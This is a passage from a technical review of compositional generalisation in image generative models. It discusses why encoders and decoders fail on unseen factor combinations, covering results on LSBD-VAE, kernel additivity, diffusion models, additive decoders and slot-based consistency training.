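The Commutative Lie Group VAE, from 2021, is designed to capture how factors depend on each other. It gives each factor several units and learns transformations that act on them. It drew the unseen pairs of floor and wall hues correctly, but it failed on the oblongs, sometimes mixing shapes and colours, and redrew the squares as blobs resembling hearts. Its codes in these tests were highly disentangled, with scores of about 0.9 or more. Montero and colleagues show the most disentangled of five runs in each case, so one bad run probably doesn't explain the failures.

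### Interaction or discreteness?

Comparing the studies by both properties gives a better answer than CascadeVAE alone.

| | Factors affect separate pixels | Factors affect the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All factors ordered | Floor hue and wall hue: success | Two coordinates of a circle: success in the middle, failure in the corner |
| At least one categorical factor | Shape and background colour in MPI3D: success | Shape with position or object hue: failure |

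Discreteness can't be the whole explanation, because shape recombined well with a background it didn't touch. Brady and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence. They trained encoders on images containing two of 32 kinds of animal and tested them on unseen pairs. The animals never overlapped, and every encoder was nearly perfect, including those trained from scratch. When the new combinations paired an animal with a background, encoders trained from scratch without labels did poorly. Both tests combined categories, so the difference between them was how the parts of the image interacted.

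But interaction isn't enough to cause failure either. The horizontal and vertical positions of a circle determine the same pixels, yet the models handled positions in the middle of the range, which were missing from training. Watters and colleagues also removed the middle of the range for a circle's position and hue, which interact too. Their decoder again helped a great deal, although the code bent in the direction of hue.

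The encoder seems to handle a new combination of factors if it can interpolate to it from familiar images, or if the factors occupy separate pixels and it doesn't need to interpolate. If the factors share pixels but vary smoothly, it can interpolate across a gap with familiar images on all sides, but not reliably into a corner of the range of combinations. It can't interpolate between an ellipse and a square because there are no intermediate images to learn from. Interaction between factors therefore creates the difficulty, and discrete factors make it harder to overcome by ruling out interpolation. A direct test would use a shape that changes gradually from a square to an ellipse and hold out part of that range on one side of the image. If discreteness is the main trouble, the models should do much better on this shape than on separate shapes.

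### When the encoder does better than the decoder

Tonnaer reached a different diagnosis in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with LSBD Representations*, a thesis chapter based on a 2023 paper, finding that some VAE-based models can encode unseen combinations fairly well even when they decode them poorly.

Linear symmetry-based disentanglement (LSBD) defines factors through transformations. A symmetry here is a change to one factor alone, such as turning an arrow or altering its colour. In a disentangled code, each symmetry acts on only one part, and "linear" means that it acts by matrix multiplication. A model that has learned what a half turn does to a red arrow might apply the same turn to a yellow one, even if it has only seen yellow arrows pointing one way.

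Tonnaer's LSBD-VAE gives each factor a circle, and a change in the factor rotates the code around it. It trains on batches of M = 32 images for which the transformation g_m from the first image to each of the others is known. An extra loss term measures how well the codes follow these transformations:

L = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ ρ(g_m⁻¹)·z_m − Π( (1/M) Σ_m ρ(g_m⁻¹)·z_m ) ‖²

z_m is the code of image m, ρ(g_m⁻¹) is the rotation that undoes its transformation, and Π puts the average back on the circle. If an arrow has its code at 40 degrees, the same arrow after a 90-degree turn should have its code at 130 degrees. Undoing the turn brings it back to 40, so the two codes agree. If the encoder returns 150 degrees instead, undoing the turn gives 60, and the disagreement increases the loss.

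The main test used two datasets of 4,096 images, each with two factors of 64 values. Square shows a square that varies in horizontal and vertical position and reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. Arrow shows an arrow that varies in orientation and hue. Tonnaer scaled each factor from 0 to 1 and held out the images in which both factors were below a threshold r. The seven thresholds ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 and removed between 1.5% and 77% of the images.

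A score for how consistently the codes follow the transformations hardly worsened up to r = 0.5, which removes a quarter of the images. At r = 0.5, the codes for unseen arrows had begun to bend away from the lattice but kept the right overall arrangement. With larger gaps, they started to overlap with the codes of training images. The decoder's arrows still had recognisable orientations and hues at r = 0.5. With larger gaps, their shapes became distorted, and eventually they lost the orientation and hue too.

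Generalisation looked worse when measured by the likelihoods that the model assigned to whole images. On Arrow, it was decent only up to r = 0.375. On Square, the model assigned noticeably lower likelihoods to unseen images than to training images, even with the smallest gap.

Differences in the data explain much of the disagreement with Montero and colleagues. Square and Arrow have no categorical factors, and both of their factors are circular, so even a gap at the low end of the scale has familiar values on either side. Every missing block therefore resembles the missing middle of the image, where generalisation succeeded with the circles, rather than the missing corner. Tonnaer also trained LSBD-VAE on dSprites and 3D Shapes, using the group's 2021 splits. The model reconstructed unseen squares on the right as other shapes in the correct position, and unseen oblongs mostly as spheres in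 the correct colour. Tonnaer didn't compute the encoder score for these two datasets because some of their factors don't clearly correspond to symmetries. The favourable finding about encoders therefore doesn't extend to the images on which Montero and colleagues found misplaced codes.

The measures also differ. The encoder score is high when the code keeps the right structure, whereas the likelihood falls with every misdrawn pixel. An arrow with the right direction and colour but a ragged outline could score well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The likelihood also depends on both the encoder and the decoder, since a misplaced code leads to a bad picture even with a perfect decoder. Tonnaer acknowledges that the likelihood may not be the most suitable measure.

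A fair comparison should test the encoder and decoder on the same factors. A readout can predict orientation and hue from the codes of held-out images, and a separate classifier, trained on images of every combination, can predict them from the decoder's output images. Both should be scored on the held-out images alone, because at r = 0.125 these make up only 1.5% of the data, and failures on them would barely change an average over all images.

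## Why a decoder fails even when given the correct factors

A decoder can fail to draw a new combination of factors even when the encoder codes it correctly. In 2021, Montero and colleagues gave a decoder the true factor values, and it still couldn't draw the combinations missing from its training data. Their images varied in several factors at once, which makes the cause hard to trace. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) reduced the task to two factors to follow the failure from layer to layer.

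### One spot, two coordinates

The network receives an x and a y coordinate and must draw a blurred spot at that point of an N by N image. It has no encoder, so a bad code can't cause its errors. The training set leaves out every spot in a square region, either in the middle of the image or in a corner. Every x value and every y value still occurs in training, so each missing spot is a new combination.

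Liang and colleagues tried several ways of encoding the coordinates, always with separate units for x and y. In a one-hot code for a 28 by 28 image, x = 14 switches on the 14th of 28 units and leaves the others at zero. In a local-bump code, the neighbouring units also respond, but more weakly. A ramp code has one unit for each coordinate, and the unit's activity rises steadily with that coordinate. A positional code, like the one-hot and local-bump codes, uses many units for each coordinate.

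None of these codes enabled the network to draw spots correctly throughout the missing region. It drew the training spots well, and with some codes it also drew spots just inside the region, where they overlapped with training spots. Further in, it typically drew several spots instead of one. Convolutional and fully connected networks both failed in this way.

### A blend of training images

The extra spots tended to share either the requested x or the requested y, as if the network had retrieved training images that matched one coordinate and overlaid them.

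To test this, Liang and colleagues gave the network the correct x and the average code for all the training y values. They did the same with the correct y and an average x. Adding the two output images gave roughly the image that the network produced for the new pair.

They also described the behaviour with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are for a given model. Let κ_x be 1 if two inputs have the same x and 0 otherwise, and define κ_y in the same way. The kernel that resembled the network's behaviour was

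K = κ_x + κ_y − κ_x κ_y

This similarity is 1 if the inputs share x, y or both, and 0 otherwise. For drawing spots, it should instead be close to the product κ_x κ_y, because two small spots overlap only if they are close in both coordinates.

Suppose a spot can appear at five positions on each axis of an image, and the training set leaves out the nine central locations. For a new spot at (3, 3), the training spots at (3, 1), (3, 5), (1, 3) and (5, 3) each have a similarity of 1, and all the others have 0. Dividing by the total gives each of the four a weight of ¼. A network that blended its training images in these proportions would draw four faint spots around an empty centre.

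Blending also occurred when only one factor varied. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw one handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it produced something close to a cross-fade between the pictures at 160 and 200 degrees, not a rotated digit.

### How the coordinates mix on the way to the pixels

The coordinates enter through separate units, so the mixing must happen later. To find out where, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer responds to a small change in x and to a small change in y. Let a_i be the activity of unit i in the layer. They calculated

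g_xx = Σ_i (∂a_i/∂x)²  g_yy = Σ_i (∂a_i/∂y)²  g_xy = Σ_i (∂a_i/∂x)(∂a_i/∂y)

factorisation = 1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy)

The first two sums measure how strongly the layer responds to each coordinate. If the two responses are at right angles, the third sum is zero and the score is 1. The table gives the score for some hypothetical layers with two units.

| Activity of the two units | g_xx | g_yy | g_xy | Factorisation |
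|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x + y and x − y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x + y and y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| x + y and x + y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10x + y and 10x + y | 200 | 2 | 20 | 0.90 |

The second row shows that, unlike DCI, this score doesn't penalise a rotated code. The last two rows show two weaknesses. The coordinates are impossible to tell apart in both layers, but the score is 0.50 in one, its lowest possible value, and 0.90 in the other, only because x has a larger scale. A tester should therefore also check whether a readout can recover each coordinate, as Liang and colleagues did with a linear readout.

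Both measures fell from layer to layer. The fall was fairly gradual in most convolutional networks but sharper in shallow ones with the ramp code, which have only a few layers to turn two numbers into 784 pixels. In fully connected networks, the factorisation score fell further. The layers also stretched and squeezed the coordinate space unevenly, especially in the missing region.

Drawing a spot does not require the decoder to mix the coordinates. For a correctly drawn round spot away from the edges, the factorisation score of the pixels is 1. But the training loss measures error only on the coordinate pairs in the training set, so a unit in a later layer that responds to one pair, such as x = 5 with y = 20, can reduce the loss as well as one that keeps the coordinates separate. Liang and colleagues also suggest that the gap in the training data forces the layers to bend an evenly filled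 square of inputs into a set of images with a gap in it.

Distortion of the internal codes accompanies the failure with spots, but it can't explain every failure. In the experiment with the rotated digit, the codes stayed smooth, but the network still blended its training images.

### Drawing each factor in image space

Liang and colleagues found two remedies, both of which make the network represent each coordinate as a picture before it combines them.

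The first changes the architecture. Each value of x and each value of y gets its own N by N map, which makes 56 maps for a 28 by 28 image, and later layers turn the maps for the requested pair into the final picture. The network builds every map W from a limited number of terms:

W_ij = Σ_n λ_n v_i⁽ⁿ⁾ u_j⁽ⁿ⁾

Each term in a map multiplies a profile v down the rows by a profile u across the columns and scales the product by a strength λ. Two penalties simplify the maps. The entropy penalty converts the squared strengths into shares of their total and penalises the entropy of those shares, which favours low-rank maps, meaning maps with few strong terms. The variance penalty favours flat profiles.

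With both penalties, the maps turned into stripes. The map for x = 14, for instance, was a band at that position running the length of the image. The network could then draw spots in the missing region, even when that region was a corner, but the same architecture failed without the penalties.

| Penalties | Error on training region | Error on missing region |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | Highest |
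| Entropy only | Not singled out | Slightly better than with none |
| Variance only | Raised | Much better than with none |
| Both | Low | Lowest |

Liang and colleagues attribute the success mainly to low rank, but their ablation suggests that flatness matters more. A map with a single spot is also low-rank, because it is the product of one peaked row profile and one peaked column profile. The entropy penalty therefore can't stop the network from storing individual spots, whereas the variance penalty discourages this.

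The second remedy changes the training data. Liang and colleagues added pictures of stripes, each showing one coordinate alone, with the unused coordinate set to −1. When a network trained only on stripes received a new pair of coordinates, it drew two stripes crossing at the right point, like a plus sign. As they added ordinary spots from outside the missing region, the network began to draw proper spots inside it instead of plus signs. Units in the early layers responded to stripes, and units in the later layers responded to small areas where stripes cross.

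For example, if each stripe has a brightness of 1, the brightnesses add up to 2 at the crossing and 1 along the arms. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing. The network needs to learn this step only once and can then apply it to any pair of stripes.

Adding stripes greatly reduced the amount of training data needed. Liang and colleagues measured how many images a network needed to put the darkest pixel of its output in the right place 90% of the time. With spots alone, the number grew roughly as N³ for an N by N image, faster than the number of pixels. With stripes added, about 7N spots and 2N stripes were enough, which is 196 spots and 56 stripes for a 28 by 28 image. Doubling the image's width doubles this requirement, compared with a roughly eightfold increase for spots alone.

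A stripe crosses the whole image, so it lights up pixels in the missing region that no training spot covered. Some of the benefit of adding stripes may come from this rather than from seeing the coordinates separately. Adding unrelated shapes in the missing region instead of stripes would show how much.

A larger obstacle is that both remedies require someone to know the factors. The first needs a separate set of maps for each factor, and the second needs pictures of one factor without the other, but an unsupervised model has neither. Even with labels, it's unclear what the equivalent of a stripe would be for shape and position, since nobody can draw a position without drawing a shape there. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their task is a toy and don't claim the remedies will work everywhere.

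### Which tasks a sum can solve

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, explain mathematically why factored inputs can lead to this kind of blending. They study kernel models, which turn the input into a fixed set of features and train only a linear readout. The output of such a model is a weighted sum over its training examples:

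f(x) = Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i)

Training sets the weights a_i, and K is the similarity between the new input and each training example. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many factor values two inputs share. One-hot codes meet this condition, and Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the condition still holds after the input passes through a very wide network with random weights.

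Now take an input with two factors whose combination never occurred in training. Some training examples share its first value, and their total contribution depends only on that value. Others share the second value, and their contribution depends only on that one. The rest share neither and contribute a constant. No example shares both, so for a new combination the output must have the form

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

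where any constant can go into either term. On the training combinations there is also a third term, f₁₂(z₁, z₂), with which the model can memorise any answer at all, even on tasks that it can't solve for new combinations.

With three or more factors, the sum can also include terms for pairs of values that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It distinguishes tasks that such a model could solve for new combinations from those it can't.

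| Task | Can the model solve it for new combinations? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add two hidden values | Yes | The answer is a sum |
| Decide which of two items ranks higher | Yes | The difference between two ranks gives the answer |
| AND or OR of two hidden truth values | Yes | A threshold on a sum gives the answer |
| Decide whether two items belong to the same class | No | No sum gives the right answers |
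| Multiply two hidden values | No | The effect of one value depends on the other |
| Use the feature that the context makes relevant, with a new pair of features | Yes, if each feature has occurred with that context | Terms for context and feature together give the answer |
| The same, with a new pair of context and feature | No | Training provides no term for that pair |

This limit prevents the model from solving the same-class task on new pairs. Suppose A and B belong to one class, C and D to another, and the pairs AB, CD, AD and CB are all new. The model should give a positive output for AB and CD, and a negative one for AD and CB. But its output for a new pair is a sum of one term per item, so f(A, B) + f(C, D) and f(A, D) + f(C, B) contain the same four terms and must be equal. The model therefore can't classify all four pairs correctly.

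In an image of a spot, the brightness of each pixel is the product of two numbers, one for how close the pixel is to the spot in x and one for how close it is in y. A sum of one part that depends on x and another that depends on y can produce crossing stripes or several spots, but not one spot that moves correctly through the whole missing region. Liang and colleagues found that their network's output was roughly such a sum, as one would expect from the theory. The match isn't proof, because they trained every layer of their network, and some of their codes represented neighbouring positions similarly.

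This limit applies to networks with fixed features, but not necessarily to networks in which every layer is trained. When Lippl and Stachenfeld started small networks from very small weights, so that the features changed a lot during training, the networks solved the same-class task for new pairs. They had learned to give identical weights to items of the same class. A convolutional network that compared pairs of handwritten digits failed completely when the digits lay on top of each other, but improved as the digits moved apart.

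### Errors on tasks that a sum can solve

Even when a suitable sum exists, training may not find it. A readout trained in the usual way spreads its weights over all the features that help, including those that respond to a specific combination. Those features don't help with a new combination, so the output lacks part of the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

They calculated its size for a model that adds two hidden values. Let S be the share of the representation devoted to each single factor, so that the share for combinations is 1 − 2S. The training set contains every pair in which at least one of the values belongs to a chosen set of p values. If both this set and the full set of values average zero, the model multiplies the correct sum for every new pair by

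m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so a model that should output 5 outputs 3.3. With p = 3, it outputs 4.3. The output is always correct only if S = 0.5, which leaves nothing for combinations. The leak also affects readouts that predict a single factor, so these readouts can make a good code look worse than it is.

The second problem is a shortcut. In one task, the context determines which of two features gives the answer, category 1 or 2. The hardest split leaves out every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In the remaining data, the answer is category 1 two thirds of the time in the first context, and category 2 two thirds of the time in the second. A model can get most of the training set right from the context alone and memorise the rest, but this strategy gives the wrong answer in every held-out case. The kernel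 models scored either 100% or 0% on these cases, depending on how strongly they represented pairs of factors.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and ResNets and vision transformers on pairs of small photographs. The networks underestimated new sums roughly in proportion, as the formula predicts, and did worse than chance on the hardest context split. Moving the digits further apart reduced the leak, and adding fully connected layers made generalisation worse. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their exact size.

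They also tested readouts on codes from 1,800 disentanglement models trained on dSprites. Averaged over many versions of each task, the predictions were largely additive, and none of the models could systematically solve the same-class task. But the formula for the leak didn't predict which codes would do better, because most were far from the structure the theory assumes.

Features for specific combinations can be useful. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) considers items that mostly follow a ranking, with a few pairs that break it. A purely additive model learns the ranking but gets the exceptions wrong, and a model that only represents whole pairs memorises without generalising. Some mixtures of the two can generalise the ranking and memorise the exceptions.

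### Larger generative models

Most image generators today are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In 2026, two groups trained such models on exact factor values and tested them on new ones. Both scored the finished images, so their results can show whether the failure persists in larger models, but not which layer mixes the factors.

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion transformer with about 22 million weights, some 70 times as many as the spot-drawing network. They trained it on simple shapes with a randomly chosen 25%, 50% or 75% of the combinations of two factors, then had it generate the remaining combinations. The table gives the accuracy on these new combinations for one factor of each pair.

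| Factors combined | Factor scored | 25% in training | 50% in training | 75% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100.0% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

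The perfect score for position and shape is compatible with the earlier failures with squares on the right, because Sethi and colleagues removed scattered combinations rather than a whole block. With 75% of combinations in training, most of the missing ones had close neighbours. With 25%, the correct factor values were no longer enough. In a separate experiment with colour and shape, they kept the total number of images fixed and found that more distinct combinations raised accuracy, while more images per combination did not consistently help.

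Their tests of new values resemble the spot experiment more closely. When they asked for a circle at least 4 pixels outside the square of training positions, accuracy was 29.7%, and some pictures contained several circles. A larger model, with 306 million weights, reached 42.5%, but results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one on new sizes.

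An unfamiliar position also reduced accuracy for factors whose values were familiar. In models trained on two factors, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 8.9% for size and to 54.4% for rotation. In a model trained on four factors, it fell from 100% to 32.0% for shape but stayed at 100% for colour. An unfamiliar size did not affect accuracy for position. These results suggest that the network mixes position with some of the other factors, as Liang and colleagues found for x and y. However, a picture with two circles instead of one might fail the size test simply because of the extra circle.

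In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 90 million weights on scenes with several objects. Each model received two factors as one-hot codes, with ten values each, and the training set left out 0 to 80 of the 100 combinations. Accuracy on new combinations fell as they left out more. Adding training images helped but did not eliminate this drop.

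The models did best with new pairs of colours for a sphere and a cube, where the two colours affect separate pixels. They did worse with new combinations of colour and number of objects, and worst with new combinations of colour and the direction from one object to another. The first result fits the earlier finding that factors recombine more easily when they don't interact. When Jeong and colleagues asked for new pairs of everyday objects, the model often drew only one of the two.

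The training objective matters as well as the input. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compares a diffusion transformer with MaskGIT, which fills in an image from a fixed set of discrete tokens. The models were trained on faces with four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then tested on the other four. The paper links success on the unseen combinations to a continuous training objective and to complete information about the factors. Adding a continuous objective to MaskGIT gave it some of the ability it had lacked to generate these combinations.

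*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) examines a different shortcut, leaving a standard diffusion model unchanged and combining conditions only when generating an image. This works poorly when the desired images lie outside the training distributions. The paper recommends intervening earlier, through the architecture or further training. Liang and colleagues' stripes are one such intervention, and earlier work by Liang's group found that they also help diffusion models draw spots. However, that work used the same toy task, and none of these larger studies tried an equivalent of stripes for factors such as shape or number.

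## Model structures that make reuse possible

Low-rank maps and stripes help only when the factors are specified in advance. Whether an unsupervised model succeeds on a combination of factors missing from its training data depends on an assumption about how the factors produce an image. Some assumptions are strong enough to support a proof, while other promising structures are supported only by experiments.

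### Images that are sums of parts

An additive decoder takes a code made of slots, groups of units that each describe one part of the scene, such as one of two balls. It draws a separate image from each slot and adds these images pixel by pixel. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* that such a decoder can draw new combinations of familiar parts.

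With two factors, the argument takes one line. Let the true generator be g(a, b) = g₁(a) + g₂(b), and suppose the training set includes the combinations (a, b), (a′, b) and (a, b′) but not (a′, b′). Then

g(a′, b′) = g₁(a′) + g₂(b′) = g(a′, b) + g(a, b′) − g(a, b)

The three images on the right are in the training set. Any additive decoder satisfies the same equation, so if it draws those three images correctly, it must also draw the fourth correctly.

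For example, a four-pixel image can show a left ball and a right ball, each either low or high. The table gives the top row of pixels, then the bottom row.

| | Right ball low | Right ball high |
|---|---|---|
| Left ball low | 0 0 / 1 1 | 0 1 / 1 0 |
| Left ball high | 1 0 / 0 1 | missing |

Adding the two images with one high ball gives 1 1 / 1 1. Subtracting the image with both balls low leaves 1 1 / 0 0, which is the correct picture of two high balls.

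The theorem requires the training combinations to form a connected region, so that a chain of small overlapping rectangles links any two of them. Without this requirement, the decoder could get unseen combinations wrong even if every value occurred somewhere in training. Suppose the training images show only both balls low and both balls high. The decoder could add any pattern to its image of the high left ball and subtract the same pattern from its image of the high right ball. The two training images would stay the same, but both missing images would be wrong.

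The argument so far depends on knowing the slots, but an unsupervised model has to find them. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that an additive decoder can also find the slots under further conditions. The true generator must be additive, smooth and one-to-one. The model must have the right number of units in each slot and reconstruct the training images perfectly. The factors must vary continuously, which excludes categorical factors.

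The images must also be a sufficiently nonlinear function of the factors. If an image is a linear function of the code, any linear mixture of the slots gives another linear function, which is also a sum of parts, so nothing distinguishes the true slots from the mixture. To exclude this case, the theorem requires the first and second derivatives of the slots' images to be linearly independent. Two balls with two coordinates each have ten such derivatives. Each derivative has one entry per pixel value, so in large images it has far more than ten entries, and the ten derivatives can easily be linearly independent.

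The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes an unrestricted generator. The factors may be statistically dependent, and the training set may lack many combinations of them, which the 2026 result of Simon and colleagues does not permit. However, the tester has to know how to divide the code into slots, and some recombined codes make no physical sense, such as those that put two balls in the same place.

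Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on images of two coloured balls. In one dataset, only the balls' heights varied, and no training image had both balls in the upper half. In two others, the balls' positions varied horizontally and vertically, but the balls never overlapped. The table gives scores for how well each slot of the code matches one ball, averaged over ten random starts.

| Data | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
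|---|---|---|
| Heights only, seen combinations | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights only, both balls high | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Both coordinates, independent balls | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Both coordinates, dependent balls | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images well, but only the additive one could generate images with two high balls. The second row is weaker evidence about the encoder than it seems, because it reports a rank correlation recomputed on the held-out images, not the accuracy of a frozen readout. A few of the additive models failed because of an unlucky random initialisation.

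### Why shape and position do not add up

The factors behind most failures in earlier tests don't satisfy the assumption. For example, a strip of six pixels could show a dot (one white pixel) or a bar (two white pixels), on the left or on the right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Dot | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Bar | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | missing |

The additive rule predicts 0 1 0 1 0 0 for the bar on the right, but the correct image is 0 0 0 1 1 0. A bar has one more pixel than a dot, and an additive decoder has to put that extra pixel in the same place wherever the object is.

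A decoder can avoid the problem by putting shape and position in the same slot, where they may interact in any way. But a bar on the right is then a new value of that slot rather than a new combination of two slots, so the theorem no longer covers it. The guarantee applies only to new arrangements of whole objects, each in a state that occurred in training, which excludes the square on the right.

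An additive decoder can't model occlusion, even when each slot represents a whole object. When one object hides part of another, the hidden pixels should disappear, but the decoder can't remove them because the hidden object's slot hasn't changed. Most object-centric models handle this with masks that determine which slot controls each pixel. These masks depend on all the slots together, so the decoders are not additive.

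The parts don't have to be added together if the tester knows how they combine. Lachapelle and colleagues' results still hold if a known one-to-one function turns the sum into the final pixel values. With an exponential function, for instance, the parts multiply. The blurred spot that Liang and colleagues used is such a product if it has a bell-curve profile. A decoder given the two coordinates could then compute the logarithm of the brightness as a sum of one term per coordinate, and draw the spot in the missing region. It couldn't identify the coordinates on its own, because the logarithm of a round spot's brightness is also a sum in any rotated pair of coordinates.

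*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) gives a guarantee of compositional generalisation for models that apply a separate function to each part and then combine the results with a known nonlinear function. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) say in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* that this proof assumes the factors are already identified, so an unsupervised model would still have to find them.

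### Training the encoder on recombined codes

An additive decoder draws a new combination correctly if it receives the right code, but nothing in the encoder's training makes it return the right code for an image of that combination. Wiedemer and colleagues observed that the encoder failed on such images and added a second loss to correct this.

The method encodes two training images and builds a new code z′ by taking each slot at random from one image or the other. If the images have codes (s₁, t₁) and (s₂, t₂), for example, z′ may be (s₁, t₂). The decoder f draws this code, and the encoder h has to recover it from the drawing. The consistency loss is

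L = E ‖ h(f(z′)) − z′ ‖²

The encoder may return the slots in a different order, so the method first matches them to the original slots. The method needs no labels or images from the held-out set because the encoder trains on images generated by the decoder.

Wiedemer and colleagues proved that a model trained in this way generalises to every combination of familiar objects under the following conditions:

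- Every state of each object occurs in training, and the training combinations form a convex set, so that the set also includes everything on a straight line between any two of them. A narrow strip along the diagonal is enough.
- In the true images, at most one object affects each pixel, and the pixels of an object share information, so a model can't split the object into independent parts.
- The decoder is additive and, on the training codes, lets at most one slot affect each pixel.
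- The reconstruction loss and the consistency loss both reach zero.

They tested these ideas on images of two simple objects that varied in position, size, colour and shape but never overlapped. The training combinations came from a diagonal strip. The model was Slot Attention, an object-centric encoder in which slots compete to represent different regions of the image. It normally starts from random slot values, so the same image can give different codes. The table shows the results on new combinations as they added each change. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

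| Version | R² for predicting object properties | R² for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With the consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting values as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder made little difference until the encoder could use it. The experiment doesn't show whether the consistency loss needs an additive decoder, because no version combined the loss with the standard decoder.

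There is reason to expect that it does. The consistency loss trains the encoder to agree with the decoder, even when the decoder is wrong. If the decoder drew a square on the right as an ellipse, the loss would train the encoder to give that ellipse the code of a square, which could spoil its codes for real ellipses. Random recombination can also produce implausible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds, so Wiedemer and colleagues expect more complex data to need a better way of choosing the codes.

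### Allowing simple interactions

Objects in real scenes affect one another, for instance when a cube reflects a nearby cylinder. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, extended the guarantees to some of these cases. They assume that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. A concept here can be an object, an attribute or an event, and each has its own slot. They rank the interactions between slots by order:

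| Order | What two slots can do | Condition on pixel x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Affect only separate pixels | (∂x/∂z₁)(∂x/∂z₂) = 0 |
| 1 | Affect the same pixel, but their effects add | ∂²x/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0 |
| 2 | Change the strength of each other's effect at a constant rate | Third derivatives that involve both slots are 0 |

With one unit in each slot, order 2 allows pixels of the form

x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + c·z₁z₂

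A model can learn the constant c from familiar combinations and then use it for new ones. Suppose a pixel has these values in training:

| | z₂ = 0 | z₂ = 1 | z₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| z₁ = 1 | 2 | 7 | missing |
| z₁ = 2 | 3 | missing | missing |

The four values in the top left corner give c = 7 − 2 − 4 + 1 = 2. For the bottom right corner, an additive decoder would predict 3 + 9 − 1 = 11. The interaction adds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, for a total of 19.

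Brady and colleagues proved that a model generalises to new combinations of slot values if it separates the slots on the training data and both the model and the true generator keep to one of these orders everywhere. Interactions within a slot must be of a higher order than those between slots. Otherwise, a model could split an object's code across two slots and still satisfy the constraints. Brady and colleagues proved this for orders 0 to 2 and conjecture that it holds for higher orders too.

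Shape and position must still be encoded in the same slot, because a product of two numbers can't describe how pixels switch between black and white as an outline moves. The theory therefore covers more kinds of relations between objects than additive decoders do, but it doesn't cover new combinations of shape and position within one object.

To put the theory into practice, Brady and colleagues used a transformer decoder in which each pixel divides its attention among the slots. For each pixel, a penalty multiplies the attention shares of every pair of slots and adds up the products. A pixel that splits its attention equally between two slots gets a penalty of 0.25, one that splits it 90 to 10 gets 0.09, and one that attends to a single slot gets 0. The model also has the usual VAE penalty on information.

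On simple shapes, the share of a pixel's sensitivity that came from its main slot rose from 57.0% without the two penalties to 95.0% with both. On CLEVR6, a dataset of rendered objects with shadows and reflections, it rose from 54.8% to 83.8%. Most of the gain came from the older penalty, which alone reached 92.8% on simple shapes and 80.3% on CLEVR6. Slot Attention with a more restrictive decoder scored 95.3% on CLEVR6 but couldn't reproduce the reflections.

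These experiments measured how well the models separated objects, not how they handled new combinations. The theorem requires the limit on interactions to hold outside the training data too, but the penalty acts only on the training data.

### Making combinations rare instead of missing

All the guarantees above restrict the decoder. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (Aragam, Lyu and Yang, 2026) restricts it much less but places stronger requirements on the data.

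In this setting, the generator adds noise to its output, and the training data come from several labelled environments. In the base environment, each factor follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the other environments shifts the mean of one factor by a known amount. For example, one might contain mostly large objects and another mostly objects on the right. With ten factors, eleven environments are enough, although there are 1,024 ways to choose which factors to shift.

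Aragam and colleagues proved that a suitable neural network, fitted by maximum likelihood, can then generate data for any combination of shifts. As the training set grows, its output distribution approaches the true one. The new means can be arbitrarily far from those in training, although the theorem limits how widely the factors can vary around their means.

This doesn't contradict the argument about the missing cell, because no cell is empty in this setting. A bell curve gives every range of values some probability. If one environment has means (3, 0) and another has (0, 3), the combination (3, 3) is rare but possible. In the first environment, the second factor exceeds 3 in about one sample in 740. With a shift of 5 instead of 3, it exceeds 5 in about one sample in 3.5 million. The theorem doesn't specify how many samples a model needs, and the number could be enormous.

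The environment labels also show which direction in the code corresponds to which factor, which can't be determined from unlabelled images alone. Like grouped data, these labels are a form of supervision, and here the tester also has to know the size of each shift.

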